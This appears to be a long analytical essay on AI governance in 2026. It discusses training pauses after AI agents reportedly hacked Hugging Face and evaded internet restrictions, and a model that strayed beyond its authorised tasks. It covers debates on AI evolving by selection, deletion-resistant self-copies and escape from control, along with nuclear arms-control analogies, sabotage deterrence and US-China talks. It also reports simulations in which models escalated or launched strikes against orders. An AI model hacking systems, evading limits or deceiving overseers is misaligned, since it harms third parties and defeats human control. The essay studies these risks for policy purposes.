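People at AI companies still decide when to start a training run, and in 2026 they showed that they could stop one. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and did not begin its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

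A longer stop followed in September, when an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access. OpenAI halted that run and said it would pause all other tool-use training of its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) reports that the company would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

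These pauses are strong evidence against the third premise, that improvement will continue without human decisions. Companies stopped valuable work at the frontier until people chose to restart it. But the pauses came after something had gone wrong, and a company has to notice a problem before it can stop the work causing it. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI needed about a week to establish that its own agents were probably responsible. With 30,000 agents at work and about 50 transcripts a week reaching a person, noticing problems depends more and more on the automatic monitors.

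Developers who are able to stop may also not want to. On 12 September, during METR's investigation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, but METR estimated that Anthropic's pace in October was about twice the earlier rate. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers did the same and could prove it.

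## Whether AI could evolve by natural selection

People at AI companies still choose which models to train and when to stop. Natural selection, which produced every wild species, doesn't depend on anyone's choices or designs. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI redesigns AI, is a different process that doesn't require natural selection.

In *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book*, the geneticist Bodmer (2022) asks whether computers could ever "evolve without human intervention". He recalls a meeting at which the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy tried to persuade him that computers would evolve to succeed humans. He argues that this can't happen unless computers learn to replicate completely by themselves and keep getting better at it. Wooldridge's book mentions self-replication only once, under recursive self-improvement, and Bodmer objects that an AI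 system that improves itself has not replicated.

Bodmer's requirement is stricter than the one biologists apply to viruses. A virus can't replicate by itself, because it needs the machinery of a living cell, but it still evolves. AI that relied on people to copy it could evolve too. His requirement works better as a test of whether AI could evolve beyond human control.

### The four conditions

A population evolves by natural selection if its members replicate, their offspring inherit their traits, those traits vary, and some variants leave more offspring than others.

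AI models replicate easily, though people do almost all the copying. They also have heredity. When a developer fine-tunes a model (trains it a little further for a particular job), the new model keeps most of what the original learned. Agents can also pass on their instructions, memory and tools without changing the weights. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* points out that AI can therefore inherit acquired traits. Unlike a blacksmith's children, who aren't born with their parent's strong arms, a new agent can start with everything an old one wrote down.

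Fine-tuning and merging both supply variation. In merging, a developer combines the weights of two related models, most simply by averaging them. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks notes in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* that every new model adds to the variation that selection can act on.

Developers then keep the versions that score best, and users download some models and ignore others. People do the selecting, but this can still be natural selection. *The causes of COVID-19* quotes the philosopher Robert Brandon's view that artificial selection is one type of natural selection. AI already evolves through deliberate human selection, as dogs and wheat have, and the open question is whether it could come to evolve without it, as weeds and viruses do.

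### Selection in a simulated market

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) deliberately set up all four conditions in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Twenty agents, all running on the same Claude model, did one calculation with five-digit numbers in each of 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions an agent receives before its task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. Agents that went bankrupt disappeared, and Claude produced replacements by rewriting the prompts of the most profitable survivors. Neither the agents nor the model rewriting the prompts was told how the market paid.

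In one market a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the other market wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token, or fragment of text, they wrote. The average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. One late prompt included the words "You are a silent calculator". At those prices, an agent that wrote 309 tokens went bankrupt in its fifth round, while one that wrote 160 lasted until its seventeenth and had more time to leave descendants.

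Selecting for short answers also selected against correct ones, even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers, because the model usually gets such calculations right only by writing out the steps. Across all the agents, answer length and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82. Animal breeders see the same problem in chickens, which often have weak legs because farmers bred them to grow fast.

When Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random instead, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. The change was not statistically significant, but it suggests that Claude may tend to write more careful prompts even without selection, which could explain part of the rise in the first market. It also makes the fall in the second market more striking, because selection would have had to overcome that tendency.

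The experimenters set the prices, so this was selective breeding for a badly chosen goal. A buyer who checked the answers would have stopped paying, but many buyers can't check them. Most real AI systems also do charge for tokens or limit them.

### Why competition might favour selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expected economic and military competition to have such effects on a far larger scale. His argument has two premises:

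1. Companies and armed forces compete, so they will adopt and copy whichever AI agents work best, whatever the original developers intended.
2. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
3. So the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build safe ones.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with two colleagues, uses "selfish" for any trait that expands AI's influence at people's expense, without implying a motive. By that definition, an AI system is selfish if it helps engineers build more intelligent successors that people understand less well.

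Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its agent not to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it tends to earn more, and other companies copy it. He adds that evolution depends on the number of generations, not years, and that AI generations could take minutes. A new generation of prompts can already be produced that quickly, but a leading model still takes months to train.

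The second premise is the weak point, because what selection favours depends on the penalties. If breaking a rule earns a company *g* and brings a fine *F* with probability *p*, breaking it pays on average only when *g* is greater than *pF*. A regulator can therefore change which agents spread by raising the fine or catching more offenders, and Hendrycks recommends regulation. In *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argued that companies, customers and regulators currently favour obedient AI. They agreed that AI reproducing and competing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

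### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (*PNAS*, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two ways AI could evolve. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, as Google does with AlphaEvolve. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and human control erodes.

Researchers have studied ecosystems of this kind in closed simulations. In one, Tierra, small programs competed for memory and processing time, and some evolved into parasites that reproduced by using their neighbours' code. These programs were not intelligent, but neither is the rabies virus, which changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects. Müller, a biologist who studies viruses, and his colleagues therefore think evolving AI could do harm long before it matched human abilities.

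They also think that breeding can go wrong. Farmers bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, traits that did not help the animals escape. Developers select AI for its ability to solve problems, and a capable system might use that ability to escape human control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that people can judge a very complex system only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Statistics supports this concern. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After a million such tests, that is three in a million. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion monitored decisions in one month, which would include about 3,000 failures at that rate.

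Müller and colleagues want governments to restrict replication, treat variants of a model as genetic material, and change the conditions of selection so that deception gives no advantage. Their institute says human control of AI reproduction must be centralised and "absolute and complete", because imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

Natural selection could act quickly on AI agents that copy themselves. Suppose a million copies of an agent are loose on the internet, and one of them is resistant to deletion. Each cycle, every copy is replaced by three new ones, and defenders then delete 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the resistant ones. After four cycles, on average, fewer than one ordinary copy and about five resistant copies remain, and the number of resistant copies grows by half each cycle.

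The same calculation shows that control can work without being perfect. If each copy leaves *R* new ones, the population shrinks as long as defenders delete more than 1 − 1/*R* of them. At *R* = 3 the threshold is two-thirds, so deleting 70 per cent of the resistant copies would have been enough. At *R* = 1,000 the threshold is 99.9 per cent. Software is easy to copy, which suggests a high *R*, but every running copy of a large model needs expensive chips, which lowers *R*. Perfect control is impossible anyway for models whose weights people have already downloaded.

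### Domesticated or feral

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but denies that AI is close to it. He published a shorter version in *PNAS* as "Domesticated, not feral". Müller and colleagues had described the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own software, as moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry correctly replies that people chose the coding tests that determine which versions of that system reproduce.

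The two sides disagree more deeply about AI that anyone can download and modify. Müller and colleagues think that when so many users, hobbyists and criminals choose what to copy, the process resembles an ecology more than a farm. Boudry compares these AIs to medieval crops and dogs, which thousands of people bred without a central plan. He thinks such variety makes it less likely that all AI will turn out selfish. He argues that if criminals breed AI for hacking, the harm comes from human intentions, not blind evolution.

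That distinction is fair, but it matters less to the victims. Thousands of breeders are also much harder to regulate than one company, even if each controls his own animals. Some cases fall in between. An essay on domestication published by Human Progress defines a domestic animal as one whose reproduction people control, and counts house cats as only partly domesticated because most roam.

In response to the worry about breeding AI for intelligence, Boudry says that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence, because a chess program can only choose moves. AI agents in 2026 can write software and use other people's computers, so becoming more capable could help them avoid supervision.

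Boudry argues that language models produce deceptive text because they imitate human writing, and that companies respond by training it out. Boudry adds in *What Does AI Want?* that deception in biology helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, whereas a deployed model gains nothing by it. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives AI leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training. They are right about the immediate danger, because a false answer misleads an inspector regardless of who benefits. But Boudry is right that deception would build up over generations only if deceptive variants left more copies. Training could accidentally cause this buildup if it removed only the deception that testers noticed.

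Müller and colleagues argue that the danger is near, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without a person directing each step. They concede that this ability did not evolve. The experiments show that one of the four conditions can be met without people, but a wild population would also have to find computers to run on, survive attempts to delete it, and pass on useful changes.

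Müller and colleagues appeal to precaution, quoting the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that governments must prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that precaution can also cause harm. In his view, opposition to nuclear power has caused tens of thousands of early deaths, because countries burned fossil fuels instead. He accepts, however, that some risks are bad enough to justify giving up large benefits.

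The Rio Declaration does not support their conclusion, since it covers only cost-effective measures. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which Boudry supports, would qualify because hardly anyone needs to release one. Central control over every copy of every model would be far more burdensome and would end the open publication of weights. The exchange therefore settles the case for the ban but not for central control.

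### Can a system become a lineage?

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems unless they can tell which one they are looking at. They propose that an assessor check an AI system for five properties:

- it can create new copies of itself or start new agents;
- its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions;
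- it can vary them, for instance by rewriting or merging;
- something selects among the variants, such as test scores, profits or success at avoiding detection;
- it can act on the outside world through browsers, cloud computing or robots.

Pilgrim's simulated market had the first four, but it was harmless because its agents could only submit an answer. This is a good reason to examine the whole system and not only the model, which was an ordinary commercial one.

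Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, fine-tuned parts and merges. They would forbid agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and would require that developers be able to revoke any variant. A company could follow these rules for agents on its own computers, but it could not revoke a variant that a stranger had made from downloaded weights.

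They call for measurable thresholds, but none of the rules they list includes a number. Epidemiologists would suggest using the average number of surviving copies that each copy produces without human approval. Like the multiplication factor in a reactor, this number has a threshold at 1. Developers could measure it in a closed test, though an agent might spread faster or slower on the internet.

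### Pathogens and invasive species as precedents

Bodmer says that pathogens are dangerous because they reproduce, which is why Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning geneticist, considered biological weapons far worse than chemical ones. Uranium, plutonium and electricity do not reproduce. The owner of plutonium in a vault can therefore keep accounts of it, and an electrical fault ends when someone cuts the current. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* compares AI to organisms that, like pathogens, spread by reproducing. Cane toads are an invasive species in Australia, which imported about a hundred in 1935, bred them in captivity and released the offspring to eat beetles in its sugar fields. Their descendants now number in the millions, and those at the front of the invasion have evolved longer legs and spread faster.

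Biology would therefore be the better precedent for AI that reproduced without permission. Governance would focus more on preventing release, because eradication rarely works. Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. Developers would test self-replicating agents only in sealed environments, as virologists handle dangerous viruses in secure laboratories. Governments would also watch for escaped agents while they were still few, and repairing software flaws would lower *R*, as vaccination does.

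Doctors also use several drugs at once. If one bacterium in a million resists the first drug, one in a million resists the second, and the two kinds of resistance are independent, only one in a trillion resists both. Separate controls on an AI agent's access to computing power, passwords and the internet might work the same way. They would offer less protection if one skill, such as finding flaws in software, defeated all of them.

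Boudry takes some comfort from the fact that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, that viruses often become milder, and that decades of conflict between computer viruses and antivirus software have not produced a catastrophe. But the reason viruses become milder may not apply to AI. The myxoma virus, which Australia released in 1950 to control rabbits, at first killed more than 99 per cent of those it infected. Milder strains soon took over, because a rabbit that lived longer could infect more rabbits. Escaped AI would need working computers, so selection would favour sparing people only while people kept the computers running. A parasite can also destroy one host species while living in others that tolerate it, which is partly how a fungus has helped to wipe out dozens of frog species.

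The two sides also disagree over the lessons of the COVID-19 pandemic. Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", and later explained that people had known every conceivable route to such a disease and could have regulated those routes better. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and he stresses that coronaviruses had already evolved in wild animals for many millions of years. If he is right, escaped AI would at first be a much less well-adapted parasite than a coronavirus. But such evolution can also begin with an escape. According to one theory, viruses began as parts of cells that broke free, and bturtel applies this theory to AI in *Darwin's LLMs*.

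*Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) addresses the same problem in machines that build their own offspring. It proposes that robots reproduce only in central facilities with a "kill switch", and that they might depend on an ingredient whose supply people control. Large AI models already depend on such an ingredient, advanced chips. Controls on chips, like those on nuclear material, could therefore help contain AI even if it came to behave like a pathogen, but they would do little against a small model that runs on an ordinary computer.

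## Agreements between rival powers

Physicists tried to keep the bomb from spreading before anyone had built one, and governments tried again within a year of Hiroshima, but both attempts failed. The agreements that worked came later, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other.

### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. In early 1939, when uranium seemed able to sustain a chain reaction, he asked other physicists to stop publishing on the subject so that German scientists would not read about it. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, and in April published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. The same month, German scientists told their government that a bomb might be possible.

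The next year Szilard got Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, rejected it and turned to heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them. Withholding results also raised suspicion in the Soviet Union, where the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped printing anything on fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

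Szilard also tried to warn politicians. He drafted the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that told President Roosevelt about the danger of a German bomb and helped start the American bomb project. Hatz reports that Katja Grace (2015), who studied Szilard as a possible model for people worried about AI, found his success limited or ambiguous at best. Grace still thinks he probably helped bring about later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others might use their research.

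Wartime security was far stricter, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, still gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy. Because of this spying, Ord advises against leaving AI safety research until the last moment. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), whose work Hatz also reviews, add that secrecy can do harm even when nothing leaks, because it damages deliberation inside an organisation and the trust that cooperation requires.

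These findings are compatible, because Szilard wanted to hide a few technical results from an enemy, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe worry about hiding a whole project from people who could have helped decide what to do with it. An AI company could guard its model weights and still tell governments how capable its models are.

### International ownership of the atom

Niels Bohr wanted to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before the Americans used it, so that negotiations could begin before an arms race. He proposed this to Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944. They refused and agreed to make sure that he leaked nothing to the Russians.

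In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, released a detailed plan for international control of atomic energy. Its advisers, led by the public-power administrator David Lilienthal and including Oppenheimer, did not believe that inspections alone would be enough. If each country ran its own enrichment plants, inspectors would have to judge what the country meant to do with them. The advisers proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, leaving safer work to individual countries. A government that opened its own uranium mine would then be breaking the rules, whatever its reason. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no country could gain much by seizing those on its own soil, and a seizure would warn the others.

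The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto, and said that the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy all nuclear weapons and discuss controls afterwards.

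Either order left one side exposed if the process broke down halfway. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its own programme and opened its territory while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs with no way to know whether the Soviet Union was building any. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, during the talks. A UN commission approved Baruch's plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never put into effect.

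Zaidi and Dafoe blame the failure of the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear technology on growing Cold War tension, reluctance to give up sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Stalin was already building a bomb and might have refused any plan, so we can't conclude that a fairer one would have succeeded. An AI agreement would also face the problem of who moves first. If the leading country offered to stop training new models but kept its existing ones, its rivals would expect it to stay ahead permanently, but it would suspect a trap if it had to delete its models first.

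Zaidi and Dafoe, according to Hatz, also conclude that a shock can briefly make radical ideas respectable. Between 1944 and 1951, leaders seriously discussed proposals that would normally have looked naive. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) have revived Acheson and Lilienthal's idea for new technologies, while admitting that it has no modern precedent and would require states to give up a good deal of sovereignty. The 1940s are good evidence that such an opening can close quickly, but not that AI will produce one or that anyone would use it better. If an opening does come, a government with a finished plan will have an advantage over one that has to start drafting.

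### How the superpowers came to agree

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how nuclear policy changed as the American lead shrank. In the 1940s and 1950s the United States enlarged its stockpile to preserve its advantage. By the early 1960s it had lost much of that advantage, and both it and the Soviet Union could absorb a first strike and still destroy the attacker, a situation strategists called mutual assured destruction.

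The United States and the Soviet Union both had reason to fear a war that neither intended. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, so in 1963 the two governments set up a direct line. The agreement did not require either side to give up weapons or admit inspectors.

Both also wanted to keep the bomb from other countries. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them for the time being, but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any, and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) think this became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in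 stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty preserved the lead of the five countries it recognised as nuclear powers, yet almost every country has joined it, so an unequal agreement can succeed. It helped that the two strongest rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, were roughly equal, and that countries forgoing nuclear weapons gained some assurance that their neighbours would do the same. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea withdrew.

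The superpowers agreed to limit their own weapons after both saw that some of those weapons made a crisis more dangerous. Suppose it takes two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker uses up two missiles to destroy one and gains nothing by striking first. If each carries ten, one missile can destroy five, so both sides have a reason to strike before they lose theirs. Missile defences could have a similar effect, because a country might be tempted to strike first if it expected to block the weakened retaliation. The two countries therefore restricted missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, deliberately leaving themselves vulnerable.

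Agreements between rival powers can end. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

Fujimoto and Benz consider nuclear arms control a useful template for military AI but suggest it may be too early for limits, since governments are still working out what they want AI for. They point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without requiring anyone to give up a capability. The speed of AI progress is another obstacle. The talks that produced the 1972 treaty took two and a half years. At the rate METR has measured since 2023, the length of task that AI can complete would double about seven times in that period.

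### Sharing safety techniques with a rival

In the early 1960s American engineers began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent detonation unless someone enters a code. A stolen Soviet warhead or a rogue Soviet officer would have endangered Americans too, so the United States had reason to want Soviet weapons locked as well. In 1962 a Pentagon official described the idea in a public speech. But when China asked for help with locks in the 1990s, the American government refused, fearing that the details would reveal too much about how its own weapons worked.

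Jeffrey Ding (2024) compared American efforts to share safety technology with the Soviet Union, with Russia and with China. According to Hatz's summary, he found that the outcome depends on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other. Sharing more complex technology requires close technical cooperation, which could expose each side's sensitive information, so the two sides need a high degree of trust.

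An AI laboratory could likewise publish the idea of using one model to monitor another, and a rival could build its own version. The laboratory would be much more reluctant to help the rival's engineers install a safeguard that depended on the inner workings of both companies' models. Some safety knowledge also makes models more capable. For example, a technique that makes an agent more reliable at following instructions also makes it a better agent. Ding's conditions therefore suggest starting with test procedures and accident reports, which laboratories can easily describe without handing over a model.

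### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, adapts nuclear deterrence to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It works roughly like this:

1. One state, or a company within it, makes a bid for superintelligence, for example by handing AI research over to AI systems.
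2. Rival states learn of it, mainly through spying.
3. They expect either that the project will succeed and give its owner dominance over them, or that its owner will lose control of the system.
4. They sabotage it, beginning with hidden cyberattacks on training runs, then open attacks on power or cooling, and finally attacks on the data centres themselves.
5. Expecting this, no state makes the bid.

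Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that states are already in roughly this position, because AI projects are easy to sabotage. To keep the situation stable, they want governments to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and eventually accept inspections. A government that fears sabotage has a reason to let others see that it isn't making a bid for dominance. In this way, MAIM would support agreements on AI as mutual vulnerability supported the nuclear treaties.

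The threat of sabotage is a weaker deterrent than the threat of nuclear retaliation because the target has less to lose. Suppose a government would gain *G* if its AI project succeeded and lose *K* if rivals wrecked it, and that rivals would notice and stop it with probability *p*. The expected gain from going ahead exceeds the expected loss if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pK*, or equivalently if *p* is less than *G*/(*G* + *K*). A country that starts a nuclear war could lose its cities, so *K* is enormous and even a small chance of retaliation may deter it. A country whose data centre fails loses money and time. If it values superintelligence at nine times that loss, its rivals must be able to stop it more than 90 per cent of the time to deter it.

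Rival powers might not be able to stop an AI project by sabotage, because its developer can keep copies of the weights elsewhere and start again. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and Iran soon replaced them. A defender of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) can answer that a large data centre takes far longer to rebuild than a software project takes to resume, and that rivals can attack more than once. That is a fair answer for projects that need the largest data centres, but it is weak for work that can move to smaller ones.

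It is also unclear when rivals would act. A missile launch is a single event that satellites can see, whereas AI takes over research gradually. Nobody has said whether a foreign government should worry when AI "leads" a quarter of a laboratory's research, as Claude does at Anthropic, or only when people stop supervising the work. Some vagueness may help, because a developer who doesn't know what would provoke rivals may be more cautious. But it could also lead one country to attack what another considers ordinary product development.

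Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would be an act of war, and that country might not believe a threat to do it. Secret cyberattacks are less likely to start a war, but they are also less likely to deter, since a laboratory whose training run fails may blame its own software and try again. Supporters of sabotage can argue that letting a rival become dominant would be worse than any of these risks, but that is true only if AI could really make a rival dominant.

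Hatz also describes a suggestion by Baum and colleagues (2022) that rival AI powers could coexist if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. Although this resembles MAIM, it would weaken the threat of sabotage that MAIM relies on. If fear of retaliation prevented sabotage completely, nothing would be left to deter a bid for dominance.

### What self-improvement changes

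Under MAIM, governments have to act before a rival's project succeeds, and self-improvement would give them less time. Suppose a government takes two months to notice a change, confirm it and agree on a response. If AI research sped up tenfold, the rival would by then have made as much progress as it previously would have in twenty months. Governments might prepare automatic responses to save time, but that would bring back the danger of war by mistake, which the hotline was meant to reduce.

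Faster progress could also turn a small lead into a large one. If AI systems double in ability every four months, by some suitable measure, a developer six months ahead has systems about 2.8 times as good as its rival's. If the doubling time falls to one month for both developers and the gap is still six months, the leader's systems are 64 times as good. The gap might not last, because the follower may steal the weights or copy published methods. But a government that expected a rival's lead to become decisive would have a strong reason to act early, and the leader would have a strong reason to hide its progress.

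A state could fairly easily hide progress in software, because a better algorithm can run in an existing data centre without new buildings or power lines. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's records and staff, could only roughly estimate the speed-up there, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less. The point at which the feedback sustains itself would be a poor limit to agree on because it would also be hard to measure.

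Self-improvement also gives rivals a common interest that the negotiators of 1946 mostly lacked. A system that escaped its developers' control could harm their own country as well as its rivals, so a state might want to stop a race even while winning it. This interest resembles the fear of accidental nuclear war and could support an agreement between countries that distrust each other, but only if both governments believe in the danger. A government that thinks its own engineers are careful and the other side's are reckless may decide that it should finish first.

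Sabotage also becomes less attractive when the AI system itself is dangerous, because an attack on a laboratory's computers could disable the monitors that keep its agents contained.

In November 2026, Wang, now chief AI officer at Meta, found it hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes the essay in which he wrote this.

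### The United States and China in 2026

The United States and China discussed AI at their trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry called it their first AI dialogue under that arrangement. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, chaired the dialogue. Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House used President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese government wrote "AI".

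The incident channel is the nearest equivalent to the 1963 hotline, and it has the same appeal because neither side has to give up any capability. It could help if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other and officials had to work out whether anyone had ordered it. OpenAI took days to recognise its own agents' work after the Hugging Face attack, so a government might at first have to tell the other that it doesn't yet know who was responsible.

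On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he warned against illusions about their differences. Ding's work suggests that this kind of exchange on testing is feasible between rivals.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action. He said competition over AI would not affect this promise (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA found no such promise in any written statement after the talks. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi saying only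 that AI should always remain under human control.

The idea goes back at least to November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that Bessent's version covers far more operations, and raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

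Some evidence suggests that such a promise would be worth keeping. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which five language models played the leaders of rival nations. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violence or nuclear attack. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 newer models and found that some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. These were simulations, which a model may treat as games. Requiring human approval is also a weak safeguard if the human always approves. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

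China and the United States set their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's UDN. Neither government seems to have announced a result since.

Meanwhile the United States has been trying to keep its lead. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Bessent described American leadership as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports a Chinese spokesman's later warning. The restrictions have reportedly slowed some Chinese models, and Chinese companies are training new ones on Chinese chips. China is therefore likely to distrust any American proposal to freeze AI at its current level, as the Soviet Union distrusted Baruch's proposal.

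According to the same report, China has proposed export controls of its own on AI tools that can hack and were trained with sensitive data. If China and the United States both come to want to keep dangerous AI from others, they will share the interest that led the superpowers to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They may disagree about where to pursue it, because China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)), while Trump has promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation".

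A joint slowdown looks further off. Anthropic says it would expect to join a verified one, and Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Trump rejects slowing down because he does not want China to take the lead. Gao Wen, who sits on a Chinese government advisory committee on AI, also opposes letting fear restrain development. But he would restrict systems that can exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals, according to SIA.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, a Russian report of his remarks in Hong Kong. An AI system that redesigned its successors without supervision might well qualify. An agreement limited to such systems would restrict both countries much less than a general pause, leaving them free to compete over the rest.

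## Uranium, chips and international inspection

If the United States and China agreed to forbid AI systems that redesign their successors unsupervised, each would want to check that the other complied. The IAEA has spent decades checking that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. Its inspectors track uranium and plutonium, and some researchers want inspectors to track AI chips in a similar way.

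### How safeguards work

A country that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must tell the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where. Operators of reactors and fuel plants keep accounts in which the opening stock, plus deliveries, minus whatever leaves, should match what is in the building. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how inspectors test these accounts by counting items, weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to laboratories. Inspectors also compare each building with its declared floor plan.

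Recounting all the material at every visit would take too long, so inspectors put stored material under seals that show tampering and leave cameras running. If the seal is intact, the last count still holds. In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 cameras and carried out 3,136 verifications in the field.

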